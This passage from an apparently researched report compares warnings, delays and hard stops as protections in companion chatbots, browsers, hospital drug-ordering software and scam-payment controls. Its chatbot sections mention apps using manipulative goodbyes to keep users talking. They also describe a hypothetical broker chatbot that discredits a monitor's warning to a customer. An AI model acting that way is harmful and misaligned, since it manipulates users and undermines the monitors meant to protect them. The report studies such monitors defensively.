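Character.AI tried gentler measures before it closed the chat. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, all users would get a reminder after an hour of conversation, and a link to a suicide prevention line would appear when a conversation touched on self-harm. The company was also under pressure from courts, regulators and the press, so the later ban does not prove that these measures had failed.

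OpenAI also shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which mixes advisory and blocking measures. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes tighter limits on topics such as self-harm and eating disorders, and a rule that the chatbot must not suggest it has personal feelings for the user. That rule would prohibit some of the pleading that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Parents can block access at set times. Those with linked accounts receive alerts in a few high-risk situations but cannot read the conversations.

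An alert to a parent leaves the chat open but gives someone other than the user the information and power to act. These alerts can fail without anyone noticing. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews children's media, tested the product and found that most of its safeguards failed. The group called the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In a test of ChatGPT described in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but parents who expect an alert may assume that all is well when they don't receive one.

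Lawmakers have mostly enacted advisory measures. California enacted SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to AI CERTs, and it took effect at the start of 2026. As enacted, it requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of all ages that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. It does not require a reminder to take a break. Both laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. California's protocol must also aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which is a duty to block.

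In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules that called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide. In the United States, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill in October 2025 that would bar minors from AI companions. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025) mentions the bill alongside California's law.

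Timed notices may do little about manipulative goodbyes. In a third experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, with 1,160 people, the chatbot's hint that it had something left to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. A notice every three hours would come too late in both cases. Repeating that the chatbot is an AI is also unlikely to help, since the EU's AI label achieved little. A break reminder may be more useful to people who have lost track of time, which the goodbye experiments did not examine.

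The Chinese draft also prohibited companion services from obstructing users who want to leave and required them to stop promptly when a user asks to exit. A provider could comply with a fixed farewell and an exit button, without a second AI to judge whether the first one is being manipulative.

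## Warnings and hard stops in browsers and hospitals

Most of the evidence on AI monitors comes from short experiments. Web browsers have warned people about dangerous websites for much longer, as has hospital software about dangerous combinations of drugs, and both also use hard stops. Researchers have measured how often people heed these warnings, and in one hospital trial they measured what happened when a warning became almost impossible to override.

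### Notices and interruptions in browsers

A phishing website imitates a real one to steal passwords. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested how well browsers protected people from such sites. The researchers told 60 people that the study was about online shopping and had them buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent a fake email from the shop, threatening to cancel the order unless the buyer followed a link. The link led to an imitation login page.

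Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 both interrupted people with a warning and made them choose between leaving and continuing. Internet Explorer also had a weaker notice for sites that were only suspicious, a small box that gave no advice and no choice except to close it. A control group used older browsers that showed no warning.

| What people saw | Number of people | Entered their details on a fake site |
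|---|---|---|
| Firefox's interrupting warning | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer's interrupting warning | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer's small notice | 10 | 9 |
| No warning | 10 | 9 |

Thirty-nine people saw a warning that interrupted them, not counting one Internet Explorer user who never clicked a link and so saw no such warning. Of the 39, 30 did not give out their details, or about 77% (the paper reports 79%).

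The small notice did no better than no warning, but it had a technical flaw. It took up to five seconds to appear, and it vanished if the person was typing when it appeared. Six of the ten people missed it at least once, and two never saw it, so the result is weak evidence against a quiet note that stays on screen beside a chat.

The interrupting warnings protected even people who misunderstood them. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it, clicked the link again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding the website was broken. About a third of the people who heeded a warning still thought the emails were real and expected to lose their orders so, as in AI Watchdog, people could avoid the harm without recognising the trick.

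Both browsers interrupted people at the same fake sites, but only Internet Explorer users ignored the interruption, probably because its phishing warning looked like its less serious warning about expired security certificates. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with 20% of the Firefox group, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those", one said. Another participant decided the danger could not be great because "it gave me the option of still proceeding to the website". The override button in any soft stop can therefore suggest that the risk is small. However, Egelman and colleagues assigned people to groups by the browser they already used, so differences between the users may explain some of the gap.

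### Responses to 25 million real warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what Firefox and Chrome users did after about 25.4 million warnings during everyday browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. All the users had agreed to share data with the browser's maker. Each warning filled the page but let the user continue. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users continued past.

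| Warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error (the browser cannot confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings came from Google's list of dangerous sites, which was almost always right. Users therefore heeded about 77% to 93% of these warnings, much more than most security experts expected at the time.

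Certificate errors are harder to interpret. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the website's owner may have set up the server badly, and the browser usually cannot tell which. An earlier study cited in the paper found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings. Many of the people who continued were probably right to do so, so the 70.2% figure does not measure carelessness.

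Hard stops may explain part of the 37-point gap between Chrome and Firefox for certificate errors. Chrome came with a list of important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, on which users could not bypass a certificate error. About 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings had no override, compared with 1% of Firefox's. People would probably have been careful on sites like PayPal anyway, so leaving those cases out of the count makes Chrome's remaining warnings look less effective. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Similarly, if an AI monitor blocks the clearest manipulation and warns about the rest, people might heed its warnings less often than those of a monitor that only warns, even if it protects them better.

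Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again at every visit. Suppose a woman turns back from one site but clicks through to another, which she visits nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%, although she did the same thing. Firefox's warning also had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which may have frightened more people away.

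The number of clicks seems to matter less than designers had hoped. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate error and Chrome required one, which is consistent with Chrome users continuing more often. But for malware warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome users still continued more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change it. This may also be why AI Watchdog's compulsory written reply did not outperform a warning that people could dismiss.

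The browsers also differed when only part of a page was dangerous. If an ordinary news site loaded an advertisement from a listed source, Chrome replaced the whole page with a malware warning. Firefox silently removed the advertisement, which spared users a warning they might not have believed. Chrome users therefore saw warnings on sites they trusted, which may explain why their click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week. In Firefox, the rate stayed within one percentage point of its monthly average.

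Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. They did respond to the reason for the error, which Chrome showed in the main text of the warning, and click-through rates differed by up to 24 percentage points between reasons. Firefox showed the reason only in a second window, after the user had started to override the warning, and there it made little difference. If a chatbot monitor puts its reasons behind a link, most users will probably never read them.

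The field results were also more encouraging than those of earlier laboratory studies, in which often more than half of participants clicked through certificate warnings. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. People in the warden experiment were also completing assigned tasks for pay, with none of their own money or files at risk, and might heed a warden more often at home. But they might also get used to a warden they saw every day and pay it less attention.

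### Habituation and how to slow it

In an early study of Windows messages, described by Egelman and colleagues, people stopped reading a warning after they had seen it several times. They also dismissed a different warning that looked similar. They paid attention again only when a warning looked more urgent.

Akhawe and Felt found a similar pattern in Chrome's three most common certificate errors.

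| Reason for the warning | Share of certificate warnings | Click-through rate | Time within which about half of the clicks came |
|---|---|---|---|
| The browser does not recognise the issuer of the certificate | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| The certificate names a different site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| The certificate has expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the most common warning fastest and most often, as habituation would predict. But surprise may also matter. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked normally the week before, so the warning may surprise people, whereas a site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the same warning every time. To separate these explanations, a study would need to show the same warning to different people at different rates.

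One remedy is to make serious warnings look different from minor ones, as Egelman and colleagues recommend. Google (2024) described a new system of this kind for downloads in Chrome. The browser separates "suspicious" files from "dangerous" ones, based on the type of threat and how certain its malware detection is, and gives each group its own icon, colour and wording. Google reports that users bypass fewer warnings and heed them more quickly, but it gives no percentages.

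Another remedy is to warn less often. Chrome now asks for permission before opening a website over HTTP, an older type of connection that lets an attacker on the network read or change what passes through it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that warning about every such connection would have interrupted roughly one page visit in 50. Chrome therefore leaves out private addresses such as home routers, where the risk is lower, and sites that the user visits regularly. In a trial with a small share of Chrome users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Chrome turned the feature on by default for all users in October 2026, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). Google expects most people not to see these warnings at all, according to *Google Chrome is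 done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026). These figures do not show how many people turn back when they see a warning.

Current AI monitors raise false alarms far more often. At AI Watchdog's false-alarm rate, a person who reads 200 harmless chatbot replies a week would see about 50 false alarms. A monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of those replies to keep false alarms to one a week.

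Skipping warnings about familiar chatbots would also be riskier than skipping them about familiar sites. Chrome can skip a warning about a site that someone visits every week because the type of connection, and therefore the risk, is usually the same as before. But a company can change its chatbot's instructions overnight, as happened when Grok suddenly started bringing up South Africa. A monitor that stopped checking a chatbot after months of honest conversation would miss such a change.

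### Why doctors override drug alerts

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs through software that checks each order against the patient's other medicines. If two of them interact, the doctor sees an alert. For example, warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates for drug interaction alerts between 56.3% and 95.6%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted 7,098 such alerts in one Saudi hospital in 2020, and doctors overrode about 92% of them.

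A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, but others presumably did what they said. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a hospital evaluation from 2022, points out that the software still records an override when a doctor dismisses the alert and then stops one of the drugs or orders a heart trace. In the hospital's survey, 88.4% of respondents called the alerts at least moderately useful.

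Overriding an alert is also often the right decision. The 2020 review found that the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies of interaction alerts. The override rate alone is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well alerts work. An AI monitor's dismissal rate would have the same weakness, because a customer who closes a warden's note about the managed fund may have dismissed good advice or may already have compared the fees.

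Hospital researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, which is close to habituation. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They point out that doctors who were just tired of alerts should override every kind at a similar rate. If doctors wrongly override one kind more often than the others, they may be misjudging that particular danger. The remedy for fatigue is fewer, more specific alerts, but removing alerts about a danger that doctors underestimate could leave patients unprotected. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring whether the rate of appropriate responses falls from an established baseline and stays down. Developers of AI monitors could record such a baseline from a product's first week.

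Alerts can improve care even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. It also mentions a heart surgery unit that introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics and then saw more wound infections. If the alert caused the increase, following it more often would have led to even more infections.

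### The trial of a nearly hard stop

In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether a more forceful alert would stop doctors from ordering warfarin and the antibiotic together. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the design a "nearly hard stop", because it blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient workaround.

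When a clinician in the trial ordered both drugs at once, or ordered one for a patient already taking the other, the clinician saw a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could proceed only by phoning the pharmacist or recording that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

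In a trial that began on 9 August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all resident physicians, to the nearly hard stop or to normal practice. Normal practice already gave some protection, because a pharmacist phoned clinicians who had ordered both drugs. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the control condition as a "less stringent warning", but Penn Medicine's account is closer to the source.

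The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Normal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |

The nearly hard stop changed far more orders, but four patients in that group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm. The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial on 13 February 2007, about a month early, and the hospitals abandoned the alert.

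The same board had nearly prevented the trial because it was so confident the alert would work that it thought it unethical to leave half of the clinicians without it. It allowed the trial only if someone monitored patients for harm, and that monitoring found the problem in the group the board had expected to be safer. "These are complex systems", Strom told HealthExec, arguing that hospitals should test such software for side effects, as they do with drugs.

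A rough calculation puts the benefit and the cost side by side. If clinicians with the nearly hard stop had responded like the comparison group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response. The alert therefore produced about 85 more:

111 − (0.135 × 194) ≈ 85

That is about 21 changed orders for each delayed treatment. A changed order does not necessarily prevent a serious bleed, because most patients who take both drugs never have one. Some patients also need both, and Penn Medicine mentions that about 300 of its patients a year still receive the combination, in some cases for good reason. The trial was too small to show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused.

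The ten-minute limit may also have made the alert look more effective than it was. A clinician in the comparison group who cancelled the order after a pharmacist phoned half an hour later would have counted as a failure, while a clinician in the alert group who gave up would have counted as a success even if the patient then went without a necessary drug.

The patients' treatment was delayed even though the system had two override options. One covered only a single medical reason, and the other depended on a clinician finding time to phone. An override may not help someone who is busy, doesn't know about it or assumes that the system is right.

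### Hard stops compared with soft stops

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a later review by Yale researchers of 32 articles on hard stops in medical software. The soft stops in the review let users continue only after they gave a reason.

Of 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care, 11 found an improvement with hard stops. Half of the studies that measured patients' health also found an improvement. Only four studies compared hard and soft stops directly. Three favoured the hard stop, including one in which it saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients and found no difference between the designs. None of the four compared how often each design harmed patients, which the Philadelphia trial showed is important to measure.

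Some clinicians found ways around the hard stops. In one hospital, doctors had to state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a certain type of note, so some stopped using it. In another study, researchers suspected staff of entering false figures to stay below the level that triggered the block. In a third, many doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment in the quickest way, even when this left contradictory records. A false entry may be worse than a dismissed warning, because the next doctor may rely on the entry.

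Users of a chatbot with a blocking monitor might similarly rephrase a request to avoid the block, lie about their age or move to a chatbot without a monitor. Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops had usually involved the staff in designing them and responded quickly to complaints. One study also linked acceptance to the stops being rare.

### What carries over to AI conversation

A warning's accuracy seems to matter more than its force. People heeded browsers' malware and phishing warnings 77% to 93% of the time, while doctors accepted only about 4% to 44% of drug interaction alerts. The comparison is loose because doctors, unlike most browser users, are experts in a hurry. But the browser warnings were almost always right, while many drug alerts contained information that doctors already knew or did not need. AI Watchdog, with its frequent false alarms, is more like the hospital software.

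Interruptions make people more likely to notice a warning, but they make each false alarm more annoying. They suit a monitor that gives few warnings and is rarely wrong. For other monitors, a note beside the chat would work better, as long as it stays visible long enough to read.

Hard stops change behaviour most, but the Philadelphia trial shows that people need a quick way to get them lifted. A hospital can offer this because it already has pharmacists to call. Someone whose chatbot is blocked at midnight has nobody to call unless the company pays staff to review blocked messages. If users can lift the block themselves by clicking a button, it becomes a soft stop.

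These lessons come from fields where the danger is much easier to define. A browser can check an address against a list, and hospital software can look up a pair of drugs. Agreement was strong in the 2020 review even on the harder question of whether a doctor was right to override an alert, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97. In DISARM, kappa between the two researchers stayed below 0.5. Browser makers can also remove a safe site from the list once someone reports the mistake, so later visitors don't get the same false warning. A chatbot writes a new message each time, so correcting one false alarm does not prevent the next.

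Browser warnings also come earlier. They appear before the dangerous page loads, so closing the window is enough to stay safe. Two users in Egelman and colleagues' study thought the site was broken, but they did not need to understand the warning to be protected. In a conversation, the person may have read several manipulative messages before the monitor detects a pattern, and closing the chat does not undo their effect.

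The chatbot can also answer the user's doubts, which a phishing page cannot do. Even so, some of Egelman and colleagues' participants ignored the phishing warning because they trusted the site or the brand it imitated. A chatbot could exploit that trust much more. If a customer mentioned a warning about the managed fund, the broker's chatbot might reply that the monitor flags every discussion of fees, which would sound plausible to anyone who had seen a few false alarms. Browser heed rates therefore probably overestimate how often people would heed warnings about a persistent chatbot. Even a blocked chatbot can try again within seconds, while criminals whose phishing site is added to the list have to set up another and lure the victim there.

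## Scam payments: bank warnings, delays and police orders

A patient deceiver can persuade a victim to ignore every warning. In April 2025, police in Singapore told two sisters that their 75-year-old mother wanted to send S$67,000 to an unknown account. She believed Elon Musk needed the money to save his company. Scammers had been posing as Musk since 2022, and on video calls they used AI to make her think she was talking to him. The Star's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business* (2026) reports that she had already sent them S$600,000, the life savings she shared with her husband. She refused to believe it was a scam. In July the police restricted her bank accounts under a new law, and she was the first person to receive such an order.

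The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) does not show how common such cases are, because it sorts scams by type and by how the scammer made contact, and does not count those that used AI. An accurate count would be difficult anyway, because victims often cannot tell whether a face or voice was synthetic. In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh (2026) told Singapore's Parliament only that generative AI helps scammers produce convincing material faster and more cheaply.

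According to the police brief, people in Singapore reported 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026 and lost about S$410.6 million, 17.9% less than a year earlier. In 80.8% of these scams, the victims made the transfer themselves. A bank that only checked whether the right customer had logged in would let all of those transfers through.

### One payment, five layers

An invented example shows how a British bank can respond to a scam payment. A retired teacher wants to send £12,000 to an investment mentor she knows only from video calls. The mentor's face is a deepfake, and the receiving account belongs to a money mule, someone who lets criminals move money through their account.

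The bank first uses Confirmation of Payee to compare the name the teacher types with the name on the receiving account. The largest banking groups introduced this check from 2020, covering about 90% of transactions on two of the country's main transfer systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). If the names differ, she sees an alert but can continue. If the mentor has told her that the mule is the firm's "payments agent", she enters the mule's name, the names match, and the check may reassure her.

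A warning then appears on the screen. Some firms used to warn customers about any payment above a certain size, but now choose the warning based on the type of scam, the amount and the customer's risk. The teacher might therefore read that criminals use fake video calls to sell investments, which is more useful than a general reminder to be careful, but she can still go ahead with the payment.

A member of the bank's fraud team may then phone her. Firms told Frontier Economics that their specialists often have to talk to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they call "breaking the spell". But Goh told Parliament of cases in which scammers had coached victims on what to say to bank staff. The teacher might say that the money is for a new kitchen, and the bank has not seen the messages that would contradict her.

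If the bank is still suspicious, it can delay the payment. Most British transfers arrive almost at once, and banks normally have to complete them by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, and need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It also has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

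Finally, the bank can refuse the payment, as its terms usually allow. But the teacher could try another bank, withdraw cash, buy cryptocurrency or split the sum into smaller payments. The woman in Singapore sent S$1,000 to S$2,000 at a time so that her transfers would not look suspicious. Losing S$600,000 this way takes 300 to 600 payments, each of which looks fairly ordinary.

### The effect of the warnings

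Authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into making a bank transfer, has fallen in Britain since banks strengthened these protections, but it is unclear how much the warnings contributed. In October 2024, Britain began to require banks to refund most victims. Frontier Economics found that over the following year, the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

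The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group. Banks also introduced better monitoring, new warnings, payment holds and specialist teams over the same period. One firm reported losses about 50% below its forecast after adopting a package that included warning screens and holds, but a company's own forecast is a weak baseline.

The 21% figure counts only scams that victims reported within six months, so that the two periods are comparable. It is therefore weak evidence about long romance and investment scams, whose victims are probably the most likely to reject a warning.

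The evidence from Singapore has a different gap. The police report that they and their partners helped victims avoid at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening during scams, a large amount compared with the S$410.6 million that people lost. But we can't calculate a heed rate without knowing how many interventions failed. When the government introduced its new law in January 2025, Sun (2025) told Parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* that the police did not track how many of their interventions succeeded or failed.

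Banks could produce much better evidence. Their software can record who saw a warning and who went on to pay, just as Firefox and Chrome recorded how often users continued past warnings about dangerous websites. A bank could also show different warnings to randomly chosen groups of customers and compare how much each group later lost to scams.

### Singapore's restriction orders

The Protection from Scams Act 2025 is for people who still want to pay after these attempts to dissuade them. Before the Act came into force on 1 July 2025, neither the police nor the banks had the legal power to stop them from making further transfers, according to Sun, then a minister of state for home affairs. The police can now issue a restriction order to the person's banks.

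The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out two conditions for an order. An officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow for a scammer's benefit, and the order must be necessary to protect the person. The police may use an order only as a last resort. For example, Sun said they may not need one if a victim and a trusted sibling agree that the sibling will watch the victim's transactions through a joint account. The director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy in the director's absence, approves each order.

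A police order stops outgoing transfers, cash machine withdrawals and all credit. By default it goes to Singapore's seven major retail banks, so the person cannot switch from one to another. It lasts for up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The person can ask the police to release money for living costs and bills.

The person or anyone who shares the account can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the commissioner's decision is final. Fintech News Singapore criticises the lack of any review outside the police. This is a serious weakness, because the commissioner heads the organisation that issued the order.

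The police have used the power less than the government expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, which would have meant about 38 to 75 by 15 February 2026. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) lists 12 by that date, nine of them still in force. Of the other three, one ended because the police thought the person was no longer at risk, and two had used up all their extensions. The Star reports that the total had reached 14 by late March. The low numbers may mean that the police really do treat the order as a last resort, or that they find out about too few victims in time.

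One order went to a man in his 70s whom The Star calls Charlie. He had put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app on the advice of a "mentor" he had never met. A police officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him by phone and in person that it was a scam, then gave up and issued the order in November 2025. The app showed S$80,000 of "profits", so Charlie did not understand how he could be losing money. He accepted that it was a scam only in January, when he tried to withdraw some of the money and could not, long after a British bank's four-day delay would have ended.

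### The debate over control of one's own money

Sun argued that the law was needed because warnings had not stopped these victims from sending money. She described a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. The police and her family tried repeatedly to convince her that it was a scam, but succeeded only after she had lost the money. Sun also argued that other people share the cost, since families often have to support such victims and some victims ask the state for financial help.

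About 90% of respondents to a public consultation supported the proposals. That figure may overstate support among the general public, since people whose relatives had lost money had more reason than most to respond.

Two opposition members supported the bill but objected to how much control it took from account holders. Lim (2025), in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, argued that it gave the police enormous freedom to interfere in private transactions. He suggested that people could instead give a trusted friend or relative the power to freeze their payments for up to 30 days, and he wanted people to be able to opt out in advance. He also doubted that the police would always recognise a scam, since some victims give money to people who claim to need help with hospital bills, and the claim may be true.

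In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) based a similar objection on property rights. Poa thought account holders should be able to opt out because the money belongs to them. To protect people already under a scammer's influence, opting out would require an in-person visit and a counselling session, and would take effect only after 30 days.

Sun replied that the time limit already balanced protection against autonomy. An order lapses after its last extension even if the person still intends to pay the scammer, and from then on that person is responsible. The law contains no opt-out.

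Poa's safeguards would probably stop an impulsive victim but not a patient scammer. The people posing as Musk kept up the deception for three years and could easily have coached their victim through a counselling session and a month's wait. Lim's version is harder to exploit because people would make the choice before a scam began, though someone could still opt out during a slow scam that nobody had noticed.

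Poa also warned that an order might make emotionally involved victims desperate, and wanted the police to consult a social worker first. Sun rejected this because it would take time, though victims can ask to speak to a victim care officer. Poa's concern seems reasonable given what happened after the first order. When the police restricted the woman's accounts, she contacted an estate agent to sell her home. Her husband of 50 years refused to sell, and she told him she wanted a divorce. Doctors diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025. Her daughters are still grateful for the order, which they think saved the rest of the family's money and gave them time to plan. They now manage her finances under a lasting power of attorney.

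An order also stops regular bill payments, an inconvenience that has nothing to do with protecting the victim. The banks said that letting these payments through would require major changes to their systems. The government called this "not ideal" in 2025 and promised to keep working on it. In March 2026 it decided not to prioritise the changes, and in September Goh said they were unnecessary for now because people could apply for the money they needed. People with many bills therefore still have to ask the police for permission to pay them. By mid-February, ten of the 12 people with orders had applied for money, and the police had approved their requests.

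### Refunds in Britain and the standard of caution

Britain has relied more on making banks refund victims. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, the sending and receiving banks each cover half of the refund. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and a bank may deduct up to £100. Frontier Economics found that the maximum covers more than 99% of eligible claims and more than 95% of their value.

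Customers have to meet a "consumer standard of caution", which has four parts:

- They must pay attention to relevant warnings.
- They must report a suspected scam promptly.
- They must answer the bank's requests for information.
- They must agree to a report to the police where the rules require one.

To refuse a refund because a customer fell short of this standard, the bank has to prove that the customer was grossly negligent, which means a significant degree of carelessness, well beyond an ordinary mistake. Clicking past a single warning would not automatically count as gross negligence.

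The standard also does not apply to customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves from the scam. They can get a refund even if they ignored every warning, and the bank cannot deduct the £100. A British customer with psychosis, like the woman in Singapore, might well be covered, but the £85,000 limit means that most of a loss like hers would not be refunded.

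Customers also have to report a scam within 13 months, which is a problem when scams are very long. Frontier Economics cites data suggesting that investment scams may take as long as 18 months on average to report. The data come from Refundee, a company that represents victims.

Banks seldom refuse claims because of carelessness. Figures from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, the PSR (2026), cover the 18 months to the end of March 2026. Customers made about 438,300 claims, and banks refused 3% for lack of care. In the first quarter of 2026, they refused about 1,700 of 86,500 claims for this reason, or 2%. If we leave out claims that failed for other reasons, the share is nearer 3%:

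1,700 / (58,400 + 1,700) ≈ 2.8%

Banks told Frontier Economics that the standard is hard to use even when they believe a customer was careless, so this low rate does not mean that customers followed the warnings.

Customers are far more likely to go unreimbursed because the scheme does not cover their payment. About 31% of the claims were outside its scope. Which?'s *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme* lists card payments, transfers to foreign accounts and disputes with legitimate businesses among the reasons. Within the scheme, victims got back 88% of their money, or £316 million. Across all APP scams, including those outside the scheme, Frontier Economics estimates that victims got back 65%, up from 54% before the rules. The share returned by individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they recorded cases differently.

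People may take less care if they expect a refund. The PSR sees no indication that customers have become significantly less cautious, but its evidence is that banks rarely refuse refunds, which depends on how willing they are to refuse. Only 24% of consumers know about the policy, so it can hardly have changed most people's behaviour yet, though it might as more people hear about it.

The rules may change too. The PSR plans a formal consultation in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

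### Acting on the scammer's account

Making the receiving bank pay half the refund gave it a reason to look for mules among its own customers. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. This is some of the better evidence that the refund rules themselves reduced fraud, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most. But firms with unusually high rates might have improved anyway, and some criminals moved elsewhere. Losses from APP scams that sent money abroad, which the scheme does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025.

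Blocking a mule's account protects the victim without overruling the victim's decision. On 9 September 2026, Singapore's Parliament unanimously passed a bill extending police powers over such accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). The police will be able to have an account disabled for up to 30 days, extendable once by up to 30 more, if they suspect it has been or will be used for a scam. They will also be able to limit a suspected mule's access to services such as online banking for up to three years.

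Mules can also be victims. Charlie became a mule without knowing it when his mentor sent him money to invest that the scammers had taken from other people. Goh promised that people under the longer restrictions could still use a bank counter and receive their salaries.

### Why payments suit a delay

Banks can hold a payment because it is a single, identifiable step with a visible amount, recipient and time. The bank only has to decide whether to delay that transfer, while a monitor inside a chat has to identify which of many messages is manipulative.

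Scam payments are also hard to reverse. Under the British scheme, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims. Refunds come mostly from the banks' own money, and the criminals usually keep what they took. An honest customer usually loses much less from a few days' delay, though it could be costly for someone about to complete a house purchase. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments more difficult but saw little evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses.

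A delay also removes the time pressure that many scams depend on and gives the victim a chance to discover the truth, as Charlie did. Gradual influence on beliefs, such as a chatbot slowly changing someone's political views, has no single moment at which a delay would help. Even in a scam, a delay protects only the money. The woman in Singapore kept her remaining savings, but her daughters say she still talks to the man she believes is Elon Musk.

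## Whether blocking respects a person's autonomy more or less than warning

Singapore's restriction orders stop people from doing what they say they want to do, and a blocking monitor can do the same on a smaller scale. A warning seems to respect autonomy more because it leaves the decision with the person, although someone who decides on the basis of a lie is not fully in control of the decision either.

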